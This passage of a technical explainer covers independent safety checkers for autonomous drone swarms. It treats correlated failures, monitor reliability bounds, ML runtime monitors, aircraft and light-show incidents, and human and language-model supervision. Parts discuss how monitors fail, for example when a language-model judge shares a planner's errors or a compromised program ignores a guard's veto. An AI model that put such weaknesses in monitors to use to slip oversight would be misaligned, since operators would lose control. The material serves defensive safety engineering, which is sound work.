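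The covariance can also be negative. If gusts make only the drones more likely to fail, and late messages only the checker, joint failures may be rarer than one in a million. A checker with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than one with only different code. But engineers seldom know the covariance, because calculating it requires knowing how often each system fails in each kind of situation.

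### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They were studying N-version programming, in which several people or teams write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had improved after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

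Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the 241 results for each case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Yet in some cases, eight programs failed at once.

Every program failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. If failures were independent, then even if all 21 programs that ever failed had done so in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of eight failing together in at least one of a million cases would be about 1 in 50,000.

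Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as handling boundary cases. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, and professionals might share fewer mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a second program can still bring a considerable benefit on average, although it is hard to tell how large the benefit is for a particular system.

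Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method, because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. But if related models write both the drones' software and the checker, both programs may contain the same mistakes, because the models were trained on much of the same material. The same problem could arise when a language model plans a drone's actions and a related model judges them.

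Engineers can measure whether the planner and the judge fail together by counting how often both are wrong about the same case. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous choice in 10 per cent of cases and the judge is also wrong in 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the planner's errors. If both are wrong in 6 per cent of cases, the judge catches only 40 per cent of the planner's errors, although its own error rate is the same. The mission monitor of Kekatos and colleagues avoids this risk because it tests reports against fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

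### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the unknown covariance by asking how likely a monitor is to contain any fault that could make it miss a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it is free of faults, but the back-up is hard-wired and simple enough that engineers might make that claim.

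A "perfect" monitor, in their sense, never misses a critical failure, however long it runs. Let F be the main system's failure rate and P the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

1. The combined system misses a failure only if the main system fails and the monitor doesn't detect it.
2. A perfect monitor always detects the failure, so a miss requires an imperfect one. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.
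3. The monitor either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one occasion to the next. Knowing that it has one therefore gives no information about whether the main system will fail in the next hour, and engineers can multiply F by P.

The main system and the monitor may still share sensors or other mechanisms, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for failures that these cause:

rate of missed failures ≤ M + F × P

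Take a swarm that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so F = 10⁻⁴ per hour. Let the monitor have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and let shared mechanisms cause one missed failure in a million hours. The bound is then

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The monitor reduces the rate of unhandled failures about 90-fold, but shared mechanisms account for 91 per cent of those that remain. Reducing P to 1 in 10,000 lowers the bound by only 8 per cent, whereas halving M lowers it by 45 per cent.

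Even this value of M is demanding, because it means that only one in 100 of the swarm's failures has a cause shared with the monitor. Giacomossi and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a collision of several drones. Meeting it would require fewer than one in 100,000 of the swarm's failures to have a shared cause, even with a perfect monitor. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about the probability of shared-cause failures. That is not an hourly rate, but the reason for the limit applies here too: assessors are always left with some doubt about what two systems have in common.

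The value of P is also a judgement, and evidence about the main system can change it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, describe an assessor who learns that the main system has failed. The assessor may conclude that the problem is harder than it seemed, and so become less confident in the simple system too. Littlewood and Rushby consider this a minor concern for monitors, because a monitor's job is so different from that of the system it watches.

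Testing can't easily establish perfection either. In the worst case, according to Zhao and colleagues, even an endless series of successful tests doesn't increase an assessor's confidence in it, because a tiny failure probability would explain the results equally well. They therefore relax the requirement to "quasi-perfect", meaning that the probability of failure on each dangerous occasion is below some small number ε. For a back-up system, this changes the bound to

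P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − P) + p × P

where p is the main system's probability of failure on each occasion and P is now the probability that the back-up isn't quasi-perfect.

For a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown about twice a year for 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives a 99 per cent chance that the back-up never fails. With the same ε, a swarm checker that faced 100 dangerous occasions a week would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through just one week without failing. With p = 1 in 1,000 and P = 1 in 100, the bound for the reactor is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 11 times the bound for a back-up with the same chance of being strictly imperfect. Relaxing the requirement makes the claim easier to support, but the result is useful only if ε is very small.

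### A simple check behind the simulator

A digital twin is far more complex than a hard-wired back-up. It may simulate six drones, their software, the wind and the radio, so it almost certainly contains faults. P is then close to 1, and the bound rises to about M + F, which guarantees no improvement over having no checker. The twin may still catch most dangerous plans, but engineers have to demonstrate this by testing it together with the drones.

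A small program can count the drones in a zone, but it can't predict that three separate plans will bring drones there a minute from now.

Designers can use both the twin, to screen plans in advance, and a simple monitor, to compare the swarm's present state with a few rules, such as the number of drones allowed in a zone or the distance two drones need to brake. Littlewood and Rushby note that existing tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a formal statement of a rule. A fault in the twin then doesn't weaken the monitor, as long as the twin can't switch it off or overrule it. If the twin prevents nine-tenths of the dangerous failures, F in the example falls to 10⁻⁵ and F × P to 10⁻⁸, but the bound still can't fall below M.

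This arrangement works best for rules about distance and zones, because a few measurements show that a breach is close while the drones can still stop. It works less well for a forbidden profile, because the monitor would have to approve each collection beforehand. For coverage, the final check can do little more than report that a sector is empty.

A proof that the monitor's program is correct also doesn't cover the reports it uses or the fallback it triggers.

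### False alarms carry their own risk

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from false alarms separately and add it to the risk from missed failures:

risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

The first half covers missed failures, as before, and c₁ is the harm one missed failure can do. The second half covers false alarms, where c₂ is the harm from a false alarm, M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, and F₂ is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them.

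They suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if a false alarm can do serious harm. If tests showed that F₂ was about one in 1,000, P₂ could be as high as about one in 1,000, but a single false alarm during the tests would prove that the monitor is imperfect.

A checker makes a swarm safer only if its false alarms cause fewer accidents than it prevents. Suppose the drones alone would cause one accident every 10,000 hours, and the checker prevents 90 per cent of these accidents, or 0.00009 per hour. If it also raises a false alarm every ten hours, and each false alarm causes an accident with probability q, it adds 0.1q accidents per hour. The checker therefore does more harm than good if q is above 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. A warning to a commander could easily be that safe, but an order for ten crowded drones to brake at once might not be.

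### Two aircraft with the wrong alarm

A monitor that works exactly as specified can also miss a failure or raise a false alarm if its designers chose the wrong property for it to test. Littlewood and Rushby show this with two aircraft incidents.

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty and the tanks feeding the other two engines were very low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between the tanks. Each had known faults, and the aircraft used whichever computer it rated healthier. That computer produced the correct commands, but one of its faults prevented it from sending them to the pumps.

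A separate device measured the fuel levels and could give a low-fuel warning. But the warning system used its signal only if both control computers had failed, and the aircraft still rated one of them as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, since the control computers had more data. The condition made the warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger the warning.

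Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and would probably cause few false alarms. A swarm designer could repeat the original mistake by ignoring a simple distance alarm whenever the digital twin appears to be working.

The other incident involved American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors checked the data links between the aircraft's electronics for faults. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty link. During a series of stalls, the aircraft did roll that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover.

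The designers had assumed that such extreme readings could only be errors, but these readings were most likely to be real in an emergency. A swarm checker that treats a sudden jump in a drone's speed as a sensor fault could make the same mistake in a violent gust. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for Flight 903, and suggest using more reliable data links or adding codes that reveal corrupted messages.

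### What monitors for machine learning add and cost

Some drones use neural networks to judge from camera images whether a patch of ground is safe to land on. Nobody can write a short formula for that judgement, so researchers build monitors that look for signs that the network is wrong. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures for evaluating these monitors. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. The researchers warn that the results apply only to the network and conditions tested.

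In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used these measures on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The network made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. They tried three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and angle, another checked the general appearance of the image, and the third checked the network's internal signals.

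| What the monitor checks | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Good results rejected, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors. They would have caught about 51 per cent if they had missed errors independently, so using different kinds of evidence worked nearly as well as independence. But they also rejected more than three good results for every error they caught, a loss of availability that Dario and colleagues consider too great for safety-critical use.

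The monitors became less independent of the network when the images were poor. The strongest artificial noise impaired both the network and the monitor of its internal signals. The network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught only 6 per cent of these errors, compared with 20 per cent of errors on the normal images. The appearance monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. A drone with such a monitor would be unable to use its camera when the view was bad.

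A monitor that rejects too much can also make a drone less safe. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested a system that picks a landing spot from an aerial image. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone opens its parachute where it is, possibly above a road. The simplest monitor reran the system's neural network on a sharper image of each proposed spot. It rejected 82 per cent of unsafe spots and 10 per cent of safe ones, took about two seconds per image, and improved the average safety score by 0.144 on a scale from 0 to 1.

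With two more methods for estimating the network's uncertainty, the monitor rejected 91 per cent of unsafe spots but also 21 per cent of safe ones. The improvement in safety fell to 0.132, and the checks took 36 seconds, during which a damaged drone might run out of power. In simulated fog, which obscures both the sharper and the less sharp version of the image, the simplest monitor rejected only 66 per cent of unsafe spots.

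### A better controller can make a monitor worse

A monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, depends on which mistakes the controller makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this with a simulated car. A neural network drove using camera images, and a separate monitor used LiDAR to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before the crash.

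The table compares an earlier and a later version of the network, in ordinary traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary, later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles, later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

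In the heavier traffic, further training cut the network's own crashes by 26 per cent but increased those of the complete car, which combined the network and the monitor, by 18 per cent. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle. The remaining situations were more often hard for both, so having two different systems helped less.

The monitor still made every version of the car safer, but it would be a mistake to measure its coverage once and assume that it stays the same. Under that assumption, the predicted crash rate for the later version, averaged over all traffic conditions, would have been 0.107 per kilometre, when the true rate was 0.174.

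Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size. The car was early in its training and crashed extremely often. The test method also left out accidents that false alarms might cause.

Engineers therefore have to test the swarm's drones and checker together again after each significant update. Littlewood and Rushby's bound is less sensitive to such changes, because it assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing. But the bound covers only detection. Even when the monitor detects every remaining danger, the accident rate can rise if those dangers develop too quickly for the drones to brake.

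### What the drones and the checker share

An error in satellite navigation can make the drones and the checker fail together. Suppose an attacker makes every drone calculate a position 30 metres east of where it really is. The distances between the drones are still right, so the checker can keep them apart. But a drone that reports a position 20 metres east of a restricted zone is really 10 metres inside it. The drone's own boundary check and the central check both pass because they use the same false position. Radar or cameras on the ground could reveal the error, as long as the checker doesn't correct their measurements to match the satellite positions.

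A shared map can cause a similar failure. If it leaves out a new crane, the drones plan a path through the crane and the digital twin predicts a safe flight. The twin needs a copy of the drones' map to predict their decisions, but it should check the resulting paths against a map from another source.

Shared software is harder to notice. The drones and the checker may come from different companies that use the same supplier's code to convert sensor readings into positions. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which resulted from a poor method of removing false spikes from a sensor's data. The aircraft had only one version of this software, so having different programs elsewhere could not help.

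Engineers can trace each input and component back to its source and list those that serve both the drones and the checker. They can also avoid updating the two on the same day, so that one faulty update doesn't disable both. Each of these steps reduces M, and in the worked example reducing M is far more useful than further improving the checker.

### The checker as a target

An attacker who takes over a checker with the power to override the drones can ground the whole swarm or send it into danger. If the checker can only report, the attacker could still make it give false all-clears. Designers can limit the damage by restricting the checker to a few commands, such as hovering, and letting each drone refuse a command that its own sensors show to be dangerous.

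Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, go further and propose a final guard outside software. Each vehicle would carry a board of analog circuits that measure quantities such as tilt, battery power and distance to obstacles. If any circuit detects a dangerous value, it blocks or limits commands before they reach the motors. The board uses its own sensors and exchanges no data with the software that coordinates the swarm. The paper describes the first working simulation of this design.

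The simulation had two drones and a ground vehicle, and used real autopilot software. In one attack, a compromised program flew a drone towards a building and ignored the guard's veto. The drone hit the building at 4.94 m/s in all ten runs when that program was responsible for applying the veto. It stopped about six metres short every time when a separate gate between the program and the autopilot applied the veto instead. The guard was identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from where the veto took effect. The researchers estimate that ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

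Other attacks showed the limits of such a guard. When the researchers fed in false but consistent sensor reports of an intruder, the software confirmed the threat in every run, and only a human's refusal prevented a mission. When they held the guard's clock at zero, the guard treated all its data as out of date and grounded a healthy drone. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the guard failed to detect that its sensors had stopped and kept using their last readings. Analog circuits need no clock and would avoid both problems. But the simulated guard was itself a program, running on the same computer as everything else, so the experiments could not test whether a physical board would survive an attack on the software.

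The guard also missed a collision between the two drones. An early version of the task software sent both after the same target, and they approached each other from different heights. Each drone detected obstacles with a single forward-looking laser beam, which never hit the other drone. The researchers corrected the software and concluded that a real board must sense in all directions. A central checker with both drones' positions, or a rule against giving two drones the same target, could have caught the mistake earlier.

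## What systems in operation have shown

Few systems in operation combine drones that choose their own actions with a separate check of their joint behaviour. Several have some of these parts, so each can provide evidence about some of the five conditions.

| System | Who or what chooses the movements | What checks them together | What can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium | Programs written by outside users | A simulation before the run and a safety filter during it | The filter |
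| Drone traffic services | Each operator | A comparison of flight plans, then monitoring | The operator |
| Light shows | A script | A preview before take-off, then a ground station | The pilot, and simple fallbacks on each drone |

### A laboratory that runs other people's programs

The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where users anywhere in the world can upload programs to control a group of real robots. Its founder recalls in *Robotarium* (Egerstedt, 2020) that after it opened in August 2017, users' programs broke many robots and made flying ones crash. The staff could not forbid bad programs, because researchers need to find out which of their ideas fail. The staff also rarely knew what a program was meant to do, so they needed a check that worked without that information.

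Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, describe two checks on the prototype. The first simulated each program 50 times, with random errors in the robots' movements, their starting positions and the camera's measurements. It then calculated a safety score:

S = 1 − D/D_max

D is the energy the robots lose in collisions, which roughly measures damage, and D_max is the most the laboratory will accept. If the group's score and every robot's score were positive, the program could run without the second check, a barrier filter that corrects the robots' speeds during the experiment.

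Fifty runs are too few to find rare accidents. Even 50 runs without a collision show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 6 per cent of runs would have one. The score also averages the damage over all runs. If 49 runs caused no damage and one caused 40 times the limit, the average would be 0.8 of the limit, so the group's score would still be positive. That may be acceptable for cheap robots that weigh 60 grams and move at up to 10 centimetres per second, but not for drones above a crowd.

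Pickem and colleagues also measured how closely the simulator matched the real robots. They first had to correct its model, because the robots turned at only 46 per cent of the predicted rate. After the correction, the real path differed from the simulated one by an average of five millimetres. But their measure ignores timing, because it compares each point on the real path with the nearest point on the simulated path. A robot that followed the right path two seconds late would score perfectly, although it might hit another robot at a crossing.

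By 2020, the laboratory seems to have relied mainly on the filter. Egerstedt describes only "rudimentary checks" on the code before a run. He says the staff hope users try their programs in the simulator first but can't tell whether they do. The filter stays on unless a user convinces the staff that the program is safe. In one test, 35 robots were ordered to drive through the same point, and the filter's small corrections made them spiral around each other instead.

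The filter runs on a central computer, which limits the number of robots. In the 2016 tests, the computer took 5.6 milliseconds to calculate corrections for 10 robots and 78 milliseconds for 100. The laboratory updates its commands 30 times a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each calculation, so this version was too slow for 100 robots. If the calculation were divided among the robots, each would need an estimated 5.4 milliseconds.

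Real robots also slip and miss messages, which the first filter did not fully allow for. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) describes a stronger version, designed to let the laboratory run without human supervision. Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) reported on a year of unsupervised operation, in which users submitted 3,402 experiments. About 26 of these (0.76 per cent) failed and needed a person to fix the problem.

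This is good evidence that an automatic override can work day after day with programs its designers have never seen. However, it is a count of experiments that needed human help, not of collisions, and a robot can need help for reasons unrelated to the filter. In three early endurance tests by Pickem and colleagues, the robots recharged themselves 408 times, and people intervened three times, each time because on-board software had frozen.

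The Robotarium also makes the conditions for a useful check unusually easy to meet. The filter only has to prevent collisions, which are well defined. An overhead camera tracks every robot, so the filter doesn't rely on the robots to report their positions. Users' programs run on the laboratory's server, even when they imitate robots that decide separately, so the filter receives every command before the robots do. Most of the robots have wheels and can stop safely almost anywhere. The Robotarium has applied the same filters to quadcopters, and Egerstedt describes a demonstration in which a student steered one, without a collision, through four others flying in a circle. But essentially all of the 3,402 experiments used small robots on a flat indoor surface.

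It also provides little evidence about whether two checks are better than one. The camera supplies positions to both the users' programs and the filter, so a tracking error could cause errors in both. Some programs have no collision avoidance of their own. One experiment from the University of Texas at Dallas treated the robots as points with no size and depended on the filter to keep them apart.

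Newer experiments use learned software. In *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025), robots learned in simulation to chase or evade each other, then played the game in the Robotarium laboratory in teams of three without further training. The laboratory imposed a safety filter that the researchers could not change, but the pursuers still tried to trap the evaders. This is close to a supervised swarm, because the robots made learned choices that an independent filter could override. The runs don't show how safely the robots would behave without the filter.

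*JaxRobotarium* (2025) speeds up this kind of training with a simulator that includes the collision filter, so the robots practise under conditions similar to those in the laboratory. They may also learn to rely on the filter's corrections, as drones trained with a shield can.

### Traffic services without a central checker

Drone traffic services apply a joint check to flights by different companies. The standards organisation ASTM International sets out a common method in its standard F3548:

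1. An operator describes a planned flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. The operator's service provider consults a shared directory to find out which other providers have flights planned nearby at about the same time.
3. It gets the details from those providers and checks whether any of the blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If two flights of equal priority conflict, the operator changes the new plan, for example by taking off two minutes later. Otherwise, the provider registers the plan.
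5. During the flight, the provider compares the drone's position with its reserved airspace. If the drone leaves it, the provider warns the other providers whose flights it could affect.

The directory accepts a new plan only if the provider can show that it has the latest version of every relevant plan nearby. If two providers find the same airspace empty and try to reserve it at the same moment, the directory registers one plan and refuses the other until its provider has fetched the first plan and checked again. This prevents providers from clearing plans based on out-of-date information, as long as every operator in the area takes part.

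The system is federated, which means that several providers share the work and there is no central checker for all the flights. The directory only records where to find the plans, and each provider compares them for its own customers.

In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in shared airspace near Dallas, using drone traffic services. In August 2025 it proposed more general rules, with Part 108 covering flights beyond visual range and Part 146 covering the companies that provide the data services. Since January 2023 the European Union has had rules in force for U-space, its name for airspace where drone traffic services are compulsory. Providers authorise each flight after checking it against others. U-space is federated among these providers, although a country can appoint a single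 organisation to supply the common information they all use.

These services test whether operators can find conflicts between plans and report departures from them, not whether a group of drones makes good decisions together. If an operator reserved one large block for a whole swarm, comparing plans could show that the swarm would stay clear of other companies' drones, but not that its own drones would stay clear of each other. The services also leave the response to the operators, so a warning helps only if the operator or the drone can still avoid the danger.

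### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

Accidents at drone light shows test the radio link, the monitoring and the response when many drones get into trouble at once. We can't learn from them how well drones choose their own actions, because light-show drones follow a script. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated one such accident at Melbourne's Docklands in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

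Each of the 500 drones followed its own list of timed waypoints, sometimes only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None could sense the others, so they avoided collisions only by keeping to their planned positions and times. A laptop on the ground received their positions and errors over Wi-Fi. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 8 m/s.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:17 | The crew measures 7 m/s at ground level, the last reading before launch |
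| 18:30:15 | The pilot orders the launch |
| About 18:30:40 | The ground station shows 45 drones with errors |
| About 18:31:10 | A further 78 drones are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches all the connected drones |
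| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The ground station estimated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speeds, and the estimate on its display passed the wind limit within ten seconds of the first reading. But the figure was in a corner of the screen and set off no alarm. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there, because the manufacturer had added it in a recent software update. The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed it.

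The station flagged the position errors, but it classified them one drone at a time. Being out of position was in the least urgent category, so the pilot was supposed to act only if a drone kept drifting further away. That is reasonable for one drone, but when almost a quarter of the swarm has the same error, the cause is probably something that affects all the drones. A simple joint rule, such as "do not leave the launch area if more than 5 per cent of the drones are out of position", would have stopped the swarm from setting off over the harbour.

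By the time the pilot acted, the available commands were poor. Most of the drones sank into the water while following the command to hold position, because the motors could not provide enough lift in wind that had reached 18.5 m/s. Sending the whole swarm home would probably have caused many collisions, since the drones could not avoid each other. Landing straight down or switching off the motors would have put them in the harbour. The operator lost 427 drones, of which divers recovered 236.

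An earlier stop might have saved many of the drones, because the wind was much closer to the limit before the swarm moved away. The last chance to stop automatically was at 18:31:11, about half a minute after the first errors appeared. The script continued by default unless a person intervened. Designers could reverse this default by making the swarm hover over the launch area until the ground station confirms that the wind and positions are within limits.

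The safety distance for spectators had a similar weakness. The pilot set the geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain the drones, 8 to 15 metres outside the show area, which left 47 to 54 metres between the fence and a public jetty across the harbour. The operator's table required 70 metres for a show 122 metres high, and this one was due to reach 126. The table's distances were also based on wind within the drones' limit. The ATSB calculated that in wind at twice that limit, the crew would have needed more than 100 metres.

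The investigators also had to rule out false satellite signals. They compared the ground station's position data with security camera footage, and the two matched. This check was independent of the satellite signals, but it was made only after the accident.

The operator now flies single drones to measure the wind before a show, requires two approved pilots and has the crew decide at several points whether to continue. The manufacturer developed a pop-up alert for excessive wind, and the ATSB closed its recommendation in April 2026.

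### Orlando and Sydney

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a 500-drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. A few drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show. Afterwards, all but two drones showed green and the crew removed those two, but the fleet had never received the file containing the final flight paths.

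The green lights were misleading because they showed only that the drones were ready to fly, not that they had the right paths. At take-off, the layers of drones rose unevenly. As the drones moved to their first positions, some collided and fell, and one flew into the audience and seriously injured a child.

The operator found that the show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees. A drone 100 metres from the centre of rotation would be about 12 metres from its intended place. The same error moved the geofence too close to the audience, so the fence couldn't make up for the show's wrong position. The crew had also set the fence to five metres instead of the company's usual one metre.

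After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and recovering the drones in mid-air would also have been risky. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble. The pilot may well have been right, but the decision shows that a stop command is of limited use if people consider it too slow or dangerous to give.

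On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at the Vivid festival in Sydney. Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling* that six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt. City Hub reported in *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* that the operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment". Skymagic said the drones landed automatically because they could no longer determine their positions accurately enough.

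That is the operator's explanation, and the ATSB planned to complete its own investigation in the last quarter of 2026. The investigators will need to establish what the ground station showed and whether the pilots had time to act before the drones began to land. If Skymagic is right, the drones' fallback worked as designed, and most of the 89 still ended up in the harbour. Landing immediately is sensible when one drone loses its position above an empty field, but when many lose theirs above water and walkways, the checker also has to account for where they will all come down.

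Mejias and Roberts (2026) argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and say much less about what an aircraft should do after one. The Melbourne accident supports this view, because the drones had several fallbacks but none suited a whole swarm over water in a strong wind.

### People as a further check

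Human supervisors can notice dangers that the checker's rules don't cover, but other work can distract them. In Melbourne, the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch moving the show to avoid a boat's mast, a job that would have taken someone familiar with the software about five minutes. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot also took over some of the copilot's work. Clients and other visitors kept interrupting. The pilot had pointed out that the wind readings came only from ground level, but nobody returned to the problem.

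When drones have more autonomy, the supervisor no longer has to prepare every path, but must judge decisions that the drones make during the mission. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its OFFSET programme, in which one commander directed more than 100 ground and air vehicles. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, often rose above the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions.

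That is encouraging for directing a swarm, but less so for catching emergencies. In Melbourne, only about two minutes passed between the first errors and the loss of contact with most of the drones. A supervisor overloaded for a few minutes could miss an accident like that entirely.

Requiring the supervisor to approve every decision would make the problem worse. If ten drones each requested approval once every five minutes, the supervisor would receive 120 requests an hour. Assessing them at 20 seconds each would take 40 minutes. With 20 drones, an hour's requests would take 80 minutes to assess, so the supervisor would have to approve some without reading them properly or leave drones waiting.

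*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for deciding when to ask. Its system, CAIRN, is for drones that search for missing people. A language model assesses possible clues, such as a hat or a backpack. A separate probability model estimates which of five search strategies, such as searching along trails or near water, is most likely to succeed.

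The first rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of strategy i. With five strategies, H is zero when one is certain and about 2.32 when all are equally likely. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give two examples:

| Strategy | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Region around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
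| Waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Trails | 10% | 22% |
| Shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Contours of the land | 5% | 12% |
| Entropy H | 1.61 | 2.29 |

In the low-entropy case, a drone may act within the leading strategy without approval, but needs approval to switch to another. In the high-entropy case, it may switch among the first four strategies if it notifies the operator, and needs approval only for the last.

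The drones have more freedom to change strategy when the model is uncertain. This makes sense if several strategies are about equally good, because choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the system requests help mainly when a drone is about to depart from the favoured plan. If the model is confident and wrong, the drones can keep following the wrong plan without triggering a request.

When a new clue arrives, the system multiplies a strategy's probability by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the evidence, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For the strongest clue in the paper's example, a missing girl's red hat in a lake, γ is 0.8. In the low-entropy case above, this would raise the probability of the waterways strategy from 12 to about 20 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the regional search. Waterways would overtake the regional search only after three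 such clues. Until then, the drones depend on a person to recognise that the hat justifies a change of plan.

Other rules weigh the benefit of an action against the time and resources it takes. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, but a person or the swarm's planner must approve a more demanding inspection. Additional language-model agents check for safety, ethical and legal problems, and pass the decision to the operator if they disagree. A separate safety envelope sets fixed limits, including on altitude, distance and battery reserve, that the language models cannot override.

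This envelope is important because the language model can give contradictory answers. In one example, a drone searching for a missing cyclist who rode a red bicycle found a blue one, and the model classified it as relevant in one answer and irrelevant in another. Agents that review a plan may also make the same mistakes as the planner if they use the same model.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation, with seven drones in the scenario they describe. The drones found the missing girl after the operator approved a switch to searching the water. Each step that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning steps would take between two and a half and four minutes. That may be fast enough for choosing where to search, but not for preventing a collision. The simulation left out collision avoidance, and the researchers set many of the probabilities by their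 own judgement. They report that the system behaved as expected, but they did not measure how many requests an operator can handle or how often the operator would approve a bad one.

The second number matters because automation that is usually right encourages people to trust it. If one request in 100 is dangerous, an operator who approves everything will be right 99 per cent of the time and add no safety. The operator's overall accuracy would hide this. Designers could instead mix simulated dangerous requests into training missions, at the workload expected in real flights, and count how many the operator refuses.

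### How little operating data exists

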